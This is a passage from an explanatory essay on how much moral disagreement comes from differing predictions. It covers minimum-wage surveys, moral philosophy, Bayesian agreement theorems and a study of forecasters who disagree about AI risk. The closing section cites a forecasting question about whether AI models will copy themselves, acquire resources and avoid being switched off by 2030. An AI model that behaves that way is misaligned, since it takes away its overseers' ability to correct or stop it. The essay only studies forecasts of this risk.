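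Richard McKenzie, an economist writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that Friedman was far too optimistic, since hundreds of studies have not ended the political dispute over minimum wages. McKenzie opposes minimum wages and estimates that upward of 95% of the studies found job losses, which is hard to reconcile with the even split among economists. His account of how people use the findings is more persuasive. One study estimated that California's $20 minimum wage for large fast-food chains reduced employment in the sector by 2.7%, or 18,000 jobs. Both sides could accept this estimate and keep their positions. Supporters of such laws quote the percentage because it sounds small, while opponents quote the number of jobs because it sounds large.

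Economists' factual beliefs also tend to line up with their politics, although researchers dispute how strongly. Gordon and Dahl (2013) found broad consensus on a panel of distinguished economists, with no liberal and conservative camps. Van Gunten's *Mapping Economists’ Belief Spaces Using Survey Data* (2023) cites a later analysis of the same panel that found an ideological pattern. Van Gunten estimates that 40% to 75% of economists in the 2000 and 2011 membership surveys held ideologically consistent beliefs. Randazzo and Haidt's *The Moral Narratives of Economists* (2015) reports that the importance economists give to care for others predicts whether they think minimum wages help or harm workers. Lakdawala's *Even professional economists can’t escape political bias* (2025) suggests that people's values influence their forecasts. If so, a disagreement that began with values may appear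 in a survey as a disagreement about predictions.

### Radical moral disagreement

Friedman's claim was about economic policy in the West at one time. Many moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, are optimistic about moral disagreement in general. They have to explain why people have not converged on these truths. Realists mostly accept that the most troublesome disagreements for them would be those that even full information and careful thought would not end, which philosophers call radical, but they doubt that there are many.

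The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) collects several philosophers' explanations of why people disagree about morality. Richard Boyd attributed some disputes to different beliefs about non-moral facts, which partly explain disagreement over the death penalty. Michael Smith traced many moral disagreements to the same kinds of distorting factors that cause scientific disagreements. David Brink emphasised that people often have not reflected systematically enough on their moral beliefs. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up on agreement, even among philosophers, because people have pursued non-religious moral reasoning for only a short time. Some disagreements may also be merely apparent. If one society accepts polygamy and another rejects it, both may be applying the same principles to different circumstances.

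Only some of these explanations concern facts. A person who has never checked whether their principles fit together may still predict every consequence correctly, and no trial or survey would correct what Brink had in mind. So even if very little moral disagreement is radical, most of it may not come from different predictions. Some philosophers doubt the factual explanation in particular. In *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, Smyth (2019) criticises the popular reply that many false moral beliefs come from ignorance of non-moral facts, and argues that the lack of convergence is harder to explain than people usually think.

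How much moral disagreement would remain if people agreed on the facts is largely an empirical question, but few philosophers have studied actual communities to answer it. One who did, Richard Brandt, published a study of the Hopi people of Arizona in 1954. In his best-known example, Hopi children caught small birds and played with them so roughly that the birds died, and the adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, and did not find one. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in some basic moral attitudes.

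Michele Moody-Adams criticised this conclusion in 1997, arguing that it is very hard for an outsider to establish that two groups understand an act in the same way and differ only in how they evaluate it. An observer from Philadelphia may see cruelty where a Hopi parent sees a child learning to handle animals. They may then disagree about what kind of act it is, and finding that they share the same beliefs about whether birds feel pain would not reveal this.

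John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich looked for better evidence in work by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on violence in the United States. Cohen and Nisbett argued that white southerners are more likely than white northerners to accept a violent response to an insult because the South has a "culture of honour". Many early settlers in the South came from herding societies, where a man with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to have his animals stolen. In one experiment, Cohen and Nisbett sent employers around the country a letter from a fictitious job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight over his fiancée. Employers in the South and West sent more sympathetic replies than those in the North. When the applicant had stolen cars instead, the regions did not differ in this way.

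Doris and his co-authors think this disagreement might well persist under ideal conditions. Northerners and southerners both know what an insult is and what a punch does, so ignorance of the facts seems unlikely to explain why they disagree. They present this conclusion as tentative, and critics have replied that Cohen and Nisbett's evidence does not show what the subjects would think after trying to make their moral beliefs coherent.

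The disagreement may also be factual. The herder's revenge was supposed to prevent the next theft. A southerner may likewise predict that a man who ignores an insult will suffer worse ones, and in some places that may be correct. To rule out a factual disagreement, researchers would need to find northerners and southerners who expect the same consequences from backing down and still judge the violence differently.

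Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a shortcoming. Many would say strong emotion distorts moral judgment, but others think emotion can help people see what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests that any confident estimate of how much disagreement is radical may be premature.

### Harmless wrongs

Psychologists have tried to isolate values more directly by writing stories in which nobody gets hurt. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) presented such stories to 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States. In one, a woman cuts up a national flag and cleans her toilet with it. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. Students at elite universities mostly saw these acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, considered them morally wrong,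 and their emotional reactions predicted their judgments better than their beliefs about harm did.

A story about a harmless act can separate moral disagreement from factual disagreement only if participants accept the facts of the story. Haidt used a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many people condemn them and continue to do so after running out of reasons, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. But Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that participants tended not to believe that the act was harmless. They were still predicting the outcome even though the experimenter had stipulated it. Someone who thinks the siblings will probably regret what they did has an ordinary reason to object.

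McHugh and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalizations*, replied that people may agree that harm is a reason without basing their judgment on it. Few of their participants both brought up harm themselves and applied it consistently, for instance to contact sports, which also risk injury. So disbelief in the story probably explains some of the condemnation, but for many people harm seems to be a reason they accepted when someone suggested it.

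The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues go further than Royzman and argue that people generally see harm in whatever they think is wrong. In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*, Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) found that people automatically perceived victims even in supposedly victimless acts. Womick, Gray and colleagues (2024) applied this view to politics in *Moral Disagreement Across Politics Is Explained by Different Assumptions About Who Is Most Vulnerable to Harm*. They argue that liberals and conservatives both care about harm but disagree about who is especially vulnerable to it. Liberals tend to see the environment and marginalised groups as more vulnerable than conservatives do, while conservatives tend to see sacred things, such as God, as more vulnerable than liberals do.

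This view competes with moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped to develop. According to that theory, care is one of several separate moral concerns, and conservatives give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and purity. Its defenders can point to *When Ignorance Is No Excuse*, in which Young and Saxe (2011) found that intent mattered less when people judged incest or eating taboo food than when they judged physical harm. We would not expect this difference if people objected to incest only because they thought it harmful. Gray has replied to such evidence that the purity stories in these studies also tend to be stranger than the harm stories, which may explain some of the difference.

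How much of the disagreement is factual depends more on what people mean when they report harm than on which theory is right. Some reports are predictions. If Ben says that most kidney sellers will be in pain five years later, a follow-up study can show that he is wrong. Other reports express beliefs about the world that no study could test, such as the belief that a sin damages the soul. Others mostly restate a moral verdict, as when Ben says that a seller who is healthy, out of debt and glad of the bargain was still harmed because he sold a part of himself.

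A correlation between perceived harm and condemnation doesn't distinguish these cases, since it would also appear if people condemned an act first and then assumed that it must hurt someone. Under Gray's own theory, people who see an act as wrong tend to infer a victim. The ratings of vulnerability have the same problem. Someone who calls police officers vulnerable may mean that people often attack them, or that attacks on them deserve more concern than they get. Only the first is a factual belief, which crime statistics could correct. Treating every report of harm as a prediction would therefore overstate how much disagreement evidence could settle.

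James Kwak (2016) argues that an opponent of same-sex marriage could accept that gay couples raise children perfectly well, and that their marriages don't weaken anyone else's, while still believing that such marriages are wrong. Accepting this might reduce the person's opposition to legalizing same-sex marriage without changing their belief that it is wrong.

### Are value differences as deep as they seem?

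Even people who say they have different values may be mistaken about that, the blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018). He was responding to the writer Ozy, who had written that conservatives have different goals, not just different means to the same goals, and that about half the country is evil by Ozy's values.

Alexander first argues that even extreme actions can follow from unusual beliefs and ordinary values. Someone might do what the September 11 hijackers did, without having very strange values, if they believed that Wahhabi Islam was literally true, that the West was destroying it, and that a spectacular attack would start a worldwide uprising.

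His second argument is that people's principles are a poor guide to what they value. Some Americans say their government should treat foreigners exactly like citizens, but almost none of them want to spend most of the budget of Medicaid, the health programme for poor Americans, on clinics in Africa, where the money would go much further. Some who say the government should help only its own citizens supported sending aid to Japan after the 2011 tsunami. Alexander thinks most people have some of both instincts and turn one of them into a principle. This would explain how many Americans in both parties changed their minds about immigration within about ten years, as its politics changed, without learning any new moral philosophy.

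This is a good argument against treating political opponents as fundamentally different from oneself, but it gives Friedman little support. A difference of degree can still put people on opposite sides of a vote, as Ann's and Ben's thresholds did. Alexander accepts this, noting that the foreign aid budget has to be a specific number. The shifts on immigration are no better evidence for the factual view. If people changed their position because it was politically convenient, their values were less fixed than they claimed, but a study might still not have changed their minds.

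The example of the hijackers also depends on a very broad definition of factual belief, one that includes religious beliefs. Whether a religion is true may be a question of fact, but no experiment or forecast is likely to settle it between believers and unbelievers. Counting it as factual means that more moral disagreement rests on factual beliefs, but it doesn't make the disagreement easier to resolve.

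Alexander does describe some value differences that seem real. He and a former girlfriend agreed on almost every political question, but she thought it was good to create more happy people and he did not. They debated it about a dozen times and came no closer to agreement. He concludes that such differences exist but do not divide people neatly into political camps. If so, the value differences that matter most for policy may be the ordinary ones in how much weight people give each value, which are harder to notice and may be easier to change.

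### The factual share

No study supports a single percentage for moral disagreement in general, and results vary widely by subject. Koçak and colleagues traced most of the disagreement about AI risk and jobs to the prediction phase. Among labour economists, differences in predicted job losses explained almost none of the disagreement over the minimum wage, Friedman's own example. In the survey on kidney payments, about two-thirds of respondents gave the same verdict at every increase in supply, so evidence about the number of transplants alone would not have changed their minds.

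Some of this spread comes from what the researchers measured. Koçak and colleagues looked at the premises behind conclusions that were often forecasts themselves, while Fuchs and colleagues looked at positions on what the government should do. For these policy positions, the evidence supports the claim that predictions make a noticeable difference on some questions, such as school funding and affirmative action, and that answers about values often contain predictions. It does not support Friedman's stronger claim that different predictions are the predominant cause of disagreement, at least among specialists.

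The share of moral disagreement that rests on factual beliefs can also change as evidence accumulates. Ann and Ben's proposal has not been tried yet, so they can still disagree widely about what it would do. The health economists Fuchs surveyed already agreed on most of the facts he asked about, so their remaining policy disputes had to come from something other than those facts.

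## Under what conditions does evidence bring predictions together?

Suppose the government tests paid kidney donation in one region before deciding on a national law. Ann gives a national market a 0.7 chance of success and Ben gives it 0.4. How much the trial changes their estimates depends on those initial estimates and on how strongly they think its result favours one forecast over the other.

The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that the trial has an 80% chance of going well if a national market would succeed, and a 20% chance if it would fail. A good result then has a likelihood ratio of 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is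 false:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

Ann's odds start at 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. A good result raises them to 9.33, a probability of about 0.90. Ben's odds rise from 0.67 to 2.67, a probability of about 0.73. This is just above 0.714, the threshold above which he supports the market, so he now agrees with Ann. A bad result has a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and would leave both probabilities below Ann's threshold of 0.5, so they would both oppose the market.

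But Ben may distrust the trial because he expects the organisers to pick a prosperous region and screen the sellers with unusual care. He might then give the trial a 40% chance of going well even if a national market would fail, so his likelihood ratio for a good result would be only 0.8/0.4, or 2.

| | Before the trial | After a good result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
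| Ben, if he trusts the trial as much as Ann does | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Ben, if he thinks the trial is too easy to pass | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The distrustful Ben still opposes the market after a good result, because he would need a ratio of at least 3.75 to change his verdict. A bad result would still matter to him, because failing an easy test is a bad sign. So Ann and Ben need to see the same evidence and agree on what it shows. They are most likely to agree before the trial starts, when neither knows whom the result will favour.

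Ann's odds are 3.5 times Ben's, and they stay that way even if the two agree fully about the evidence, because both multiply their odds by the same ratios. Their probabilities get closer only because both approach 1 or both approach 0. After three good results with a ratio of 4 each, Ann is at 0.993 and Ben at 0.977. This assumes that the three trials are independent. If the same organisers screen sellers too carefully every time, Ben learns little from the second and third trials that he didn't learn from the first.

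### Theorems about agreement

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under quite general conditions, enough evidence brings together the predictions of two people who start with very different probabilities. If they agree about which events are possible, see the same observations and revise by Bayes' rule, each can be certain that their forecasts of future observations will eventually become close and stay close. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarises the theorem as showing that rational and "not too opinionated" people will agree given enough common data.

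The condition about what is possible matters because no evidence can move someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of zero. Evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a ratio, and zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. If Ben thought a successful market was impossible, he would have to attribute every good result to luck or fraud.

Bringing predictions together can also take a great deal of data, and no government will try a policy such as a kidney market hundreds of times. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates two people watching the same coin. One starts out expecting heads 11% of the time and the other 89%, while the true rate is 65%. After 600 tosses they disagree by only about one percentage point over the next toss, but their probabilities for some events further in the future still differ by 23 points. By the lecture's approximation, it would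 take almost 14,000 tosses to reduce that gap to 5 points.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, object that the theorem assumes a lot of agreement from the start. When there are as many possibilities as a continuous quantity has values, nobody can give every one a positive probability, and two people may rule out different ones. They also stress that the theorem concerns what each person expects, so someone can be certain of future agreement and be wrong. They proved that under a weaker assumption about shared possibilities, a rational person should be certain only that the two sets of opinions will either converge or polarise.

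Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about people who start with different probabilities and see the same evidence, whereas Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) is about people who start with the same probabilities and see different evidence. Aumann proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other and share their estimates have common knowledge of them.

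Aumann illustrated this with two people who consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. If one sees heads and the other tails, the first gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss and the second gives it 1/3. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Agreement takes longer if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, since an estimate of 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. They would then have to keep announcing and revising their estimates until they matched, as Aumann's theorem implies they would.

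To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge between Ann and Ben that her probability is 0.7 and his is 0.4. In every situation compatible with what they commonly know, Ann's private information leads her to 0.7. Her probability given only the common knowledge is an average over those situations, so it is also 0.7. By the same reasoning, Ben's is 0.4. But they started with the same probabilities, so their probabilities given only the common knowledge must be equal. Their probabilities therefore can't differ if both are common knowledge.

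Ann and Ben can therefore learn from each other's forecasts without seeing the evidence behind them. If Ann works in a transplant clinic and Ben advises people in debt, each forecast draws on experience the other person lacks. But if 0.7 and 0.4 are the probabilities they held before they had any evidence, the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes a shared starting point. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often go on disagreeing. He thought this might count against that assumption, but such people might instead suspect each other of systematic errors. For example, Ben might think Ann's forecast is too high because transplant doctors see too many grateful patients, and stay at 0.4.

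In *Why Argue Values?*, the economist Robin Hanson applies such results to moral argument. He grants that one person may prefer chocolate and another strawberry without either being mistaken. But people who argue about values offer reasons, and are surprised when the reasons don't persuade. Hanson thinks this makes sense only if there is something to learn, such as what a policy would cause, whether two values conflict, or what the other person really values. He counts all of these as facts in a broad sense, and concludes that truth-seekers should not expect to keep disagreeing about them.

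When Ben argues that payment is coercion, it is useful to ask him what he thinks Ann has failed to notice. He may think she has overlooked how much the debtor resembles the gunman's victim. That gives them something to discuss that no trial would supply. Hanson's conclusion is less convincing for arguments that change what people care about. Ben might introduce Ann to a seller who feels humiliated, and she might come to care more about humiliation without having been wrong about any fact. Hanson's appeal to the theorems also depends on their assumptions, including Aumann's assumption of a shared starting point.

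### When the same result means different things

In the coin examples, everyone knows how the observations relate to the truth. A coin that favours heads will land heads more often. Evidence about policy is rarely this clear. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even a very small doubt about what the evidence means can prevent agreement.

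Their simplest example can be applied to kidney markets. Suppose hundreds of towns each run a trial market. Ann is almost sure that 70% of the trials will go well if a national market would succeed, and 30% if it would fail. Ben's figures are 72% and 28%. Both also allow a tiny chance that the trials are uninformative, in which case any percentage is possible.

Suppose the trials continue and 70% of them go well. Ann expected exactly this result from a successful market, so she becomes nearly certain of success. Ben expected 72% or 28%. He can attribute the difference to chance at first, but not after enough trials. He then concludes that the trials are uninformative and goes back to 0.4. So Ann supports the market and Ben opposes it, although they have seen the same large body of evidence and began with almost the same view of what it would mean. Before the trials, each was also nearly certain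 of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other would not.

People often have good reason to react as Ben does, even though it looks stubborn. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme. But if the inspectors found residue everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

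Small doubts don't always prevent agreement. Agreement is fragile if the probability people give to a surprise falls off slowly as the surprise gets bigger, but it can survive if that probability falls off as fast as in a normal distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that when the doubt is small enough, the two people's beliefs stay close for a long time before they separate. After a few dozen trials, Ben couldn't tell 70% from 72%, and he and Ann would both be more confident in the market. Most policy questions have few studies, so large, open disagreements about the quality of the evidence are probably a bigger obstacle than tiny hidden ones.

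The same evidence can also move people in opposite directions. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice believes that Smith is playing white, so she becomes more confident that Smith is the better player, while Bob believes that Smith is playing black and becomes less confident. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The likelihood ratio for Smith being the better player is above 1 for Alice and below 1 for Bob.

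Something similar could happen in the kidney trial if twice as many sellers came forward as the agency expected. Ann might take this as a sign that a national market would provide plenty of kidneys, while Ben might take it as a sign of desperation and so expect more sellers to end up ruined. To bring their predictions together, they would need to find out how much debt the sellers had, just as Alice and Bob would need to find out who was playing white.

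Jern and colleagues used this idea to reinterpret a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime. Both groups became more convinced of their original views, and many psychologists concluded that they had been irrational. But a supporter can reasonably discount the study that found no deterrence if she thinks that most experts disagree with her and that researchers tend to find what they expect. In one version of the model, she starts out 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime and gives only a 20% chance that the experts agree with her. After she reads both studies, her confidence should rise to about 88%. The confidence of an opponent with the reverse beliefs should fall from 20% to about 12%.

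Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants reasoned like this, only that the experiment cannot rule it out. When they tried random probabilities in models of this kind, beliefs diverged in about 5% to 12% of cases, so rational divergence is uncommon but not extremely rare. Their explanation does not cover polarisation that people can predict in themselves. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that a standard Bayesian cannot predict the direction in which evidence will move their own opinion. If Ben knows that he will be more opposed after reading the trial report, whatever it contains, he should be more opposed already. Dorst argues that predictable polarisation can still be rational, but only when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how one should respond to it.

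### Which predictions can evidence reach?

Even people who agree about how to read evidence need a prediction that evidence can test in time. Four conditions make this much easier.

The prediction has to be precise. If Ben predicts "few" extra transplants and the trial produces three hundred, he and Ann can both say they were right. They would do better to write down a number, a date, and what they will count as a ruined seller.

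The evidence also has to arrive before the decision. Researchers can count transplants within a year or two of starting a trial, but if a healthy thirty-year-old sells a kidney, any resulting kidney disease may not appear until they are sixty. If parliament votes next spring, Ann and Ben will have to rely on early signs such as blood tests. They may disagree about how well these predict later disease, which is another disagreement about a likelihood ratio.

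Predictions are also more likely to converge if people can test them without taking the action they disagree about. A regional trial tests a policy on a small scale, but it may miss effects that appear only at full scale. Ben expects people to stop donating kidneys for free once payment becomes normal, and a trial in one region might not make payment seem normal anywhere. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that what matters for judging a policy is its own effect "when (and if) implemented", not the typical result in studies of similar policies. They also cite work on games in which players keep false beliefs indefinitely about moves that nobody makes. If the country never allows payment, Ann and Ben may never learn who was right.

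Finally, the prediction should concern something that happens many times. Suppose one forecaster gives a particular war a 40% chance and another gives it 20%. If the war breaks out, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first forecaster is only 2, and if it doesn't, the ratio in favour of the second is 1.33. Either result is weak evidence. But if the two gave the same forecasts for a hundred similar and independent cases, and forty of them happened, the ratio in favour of the first would be about 35,000. A kidney market would provide many cases, because it would involve thousands of similar operations, but the effect of a new law on a whole country's attitude to donation is more like the single war.

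A prediction that doesn't meet these conditions is still factual. If Ann and Ben disagree about whether sellers will be ill in thirty years, one of them is closer to the truth, but they may both have to vote without knowing which.

### Value judgments inside the evidence

So far, we have treated the likelihood ratio as a neutral number that Ann and Ben combine with their separate values. Some philosophers think that evidence is never so neutral. Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) starts from the fact that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We demand much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The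 conventional 5% level of statistical significance also reflects a choice about how often to risk a false positive.

Ann and Ben's thresholds illustrate Rudner's point, since each rises with the harm of approving a market that fails. If the trial's researchers announced only that "the market works", they would have applied a threshold of their own, and Ben could fairly ask whose values they had used.

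Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active virus" does not specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys. A probability high enough for the monkeys may be too low for the children, so no single standard of acceptance could suit everyone who might use the result. Jeffrey did not consider his position fully satisfactory, but it fits the model of Ann and Ben well. The researchers report a likelihood ratio of 4, and Ann and Ben each use it to update their own starting probability and compare the result with their own threshold.

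Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.73 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.73, and so must again have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Taken literally, this seems wrong, because people can be 73% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence, just as they can be thirsty without first concluding that they are. But publishing a number requires someone to decide when to stop checking it, and an error in a published figure can do harm.

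The philosopher Heather Douglas gives a stronger answer to Jeffrey. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and related work, she argues that value judgments enter long before anyone has a probability to report, because researchers have to choose methods and interpret unclear observations. Her best-known example is research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting a borderline slide as cancer makes governments more likely to regulate a harmless dose, while not counting it makes them more likely to permit a dangerous one. A researcher who has to classify the slide may reasonably consider which mistake is worse. Douglas thinks values may affect how much evidence people demand but should never take the place of evidence.

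In the kidney trial, a doctor would have to decide whether a seller with an occasional ache has recovered. If the doctor counts the ache as harm, the likelihood ratio might be 2, and Ben would still oppose the market. If not, the ratio might be 5, and he would support it. Ben and Ann could therefore appear to disagree about a fact when they really disagree about how seriously to take an ache.

The researchers can partly address this by reporting the result under both definitions. If the ratio is above 3.75 either way, the choice doesn't affect Ben's verdict. This works for a handful of choices that everyone can see, but less well for the hundreds of small ones in a large study, many of which the researchers may not remember making. Officials can also use only so much detail. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument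 was flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to report their results. If a minister wants to hear whether a risk is "low", "medium" or "high", an adviser whose estimate falls near a boundary has to round it, and which way to round depends on which error would be worse.

These arguments show that evidence can depend on values, but not that it depends on them so heavily that opponents can't learn from it. If half of the sellers in the trial died, Ann's forecast would be wrong under any defensible way of counting aches.

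### Can more research make a controversy worse?

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, is more pessimistic. In *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004), he argues that these controversies often last because there are too many facts, not too few, as people usually suppose. Nature is complicated, and different disciplines study different parts of it with different methods, so each side can find sound research that supports its position. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, for example, molecular biologists and ecologists looked at different things and tended to reach different conclusions about the risks. More research gives both sides more to quote, and conflicting findings make the subject look more uncertain. Sarewitz recommends that people first bring their conflicting values into the open and settle on goals through politics, then use science to pursue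 those goals.

This could happen with kidney sales. Surgeons would publish studies of how long the patients lived, economists would count the unpaid donors who withdrew, and anthropologists would interview sellers about debt and shame. All of them could be right. Ann would quote the surgeons and Ben the anthropologists, and ten more studies of each kind would not settle their disagreement, because it would come from the different weights they give to the outcomes measured rather than from how they read any one study.

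The controversy over the ozone layer is a good test of the argument because research helped to end it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, disputed this but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 research flights linked the loss to chlorine. In early March 1988 DuPont was still telling American senators that the evidence did not justify a halt. Later that month a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase the gases out.

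This dispute met most of the practical conditions. The prediction was specific, instruments could check it, and DuPont, a leading opponent, had said in advance what would change its position. Hardly anyone wanted to lose the ozone layer, so once people agreed about the cause, they had less to disagree about. But factors other than research helped settle the dispute. Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to limit the gases, before scientists had finished analysing that year's flights. DuPont had also been developing substitutes to sell, without which changing its position would have cost it far more.

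The ozone case therefore shows that more science doesn't always deepen a controversy, but it doesn't refute Sarewitz's explanation of why it sometimes does. Ann and Ben's disagreement falls between the ozone case and the controversies that more science deepens. Both want patients to live and sellers to recover, so a trial could bring them together, as the ozone measurements did for governments and manufacturers. But Ben values even a successful market less than Ann does, and he could always find a study of some harm that she considers minor. They could make it harder for themselves to fall back on such studies by listing, before the trial begins, the outcomes that matter to each of them and the result on each that would change their verdict.

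## Did opposed forecasters of AI risk converge as evidence came in?

In 2023, two groups of forecasters who disagreed about the danger of AI looked for events that would change their forecasts and wrote down by how much, roughly as Ann and Ben could do before their trial. The Forecasting Research Institute organised the project because an earlier attempt to bring such people's views together had failed. In its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions) gave 0.38%.

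This dispute is almost entirely about prediction. Both sides think extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about how probable it is, and the case for slowing AI development depends partly on that probability. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, points out in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who make decisions about complex topics rely on forecasts even when they don't state them, citing congressional hearings on AI as an example. The organisers still had to make some decisions about classification, such as ruling that it would not count as a catastrophe if all humans chose to become digital beings.

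### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

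The groups debated on an online forum for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with an opponent to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

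The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

The arguments contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like a new argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

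The two groups' odds were much further apart than Ann's and Ben's. Ann's odds of a successful kidney market were 3.5 times Ben's, while the median concerned participant's odds of catastrophe were about 330 times the median sceptic's at the start and about 210 times at the end. Moving someone from 0.1% to 25% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 330, which is more than four good kidney trials, each with a ratio of 4, would provide together.

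Opponents who collaborate on research seldom convert each other in other fields either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". Those scholars had at least run new studies together, while the AI forecasters mostly exchanged arguments that many of them already knew.

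### Measuring a crux

A question makes a good crux if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecast a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues combined both requirements in a measure called the value of information. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will be copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%, and if not, she would lower it to 15.7%.

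Their figure for Alice is the amount by which she should expect the answer to reduce her uncertainty, measured as entropy. Entropy is highest at a probability of 50% and falls to zero at certainty:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Using base-10 logarithms, Alice's entropy is now 0.2173. It would rise to 0.2575 after a yes and fall to 0.1888 after a no. She gives those answers probabilities of 35% and 65%, so her expected entropy is 0.2128. The expected reduction is 0.0045, or about 2% of her present uncertainty. Though small, this would put the question among the concerned group's better cruxes. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's own best question, the median reduction was only about 5% for the concerned and 10% for the sceptics.

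A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much an answer should reduce two people's disagreement. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the measure for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

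The median pair appear under the names Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found these abilities, Blake's forecast would rise only to 0.22% while Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If evaluators did not find them, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find them and Yael gave 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combined into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Weighted by that figure, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point smaller than before. On their logarithmic scale the reduction is 5.35%, the source of the project's best-known result, that its best shared crux should close only about 5% of the gap.

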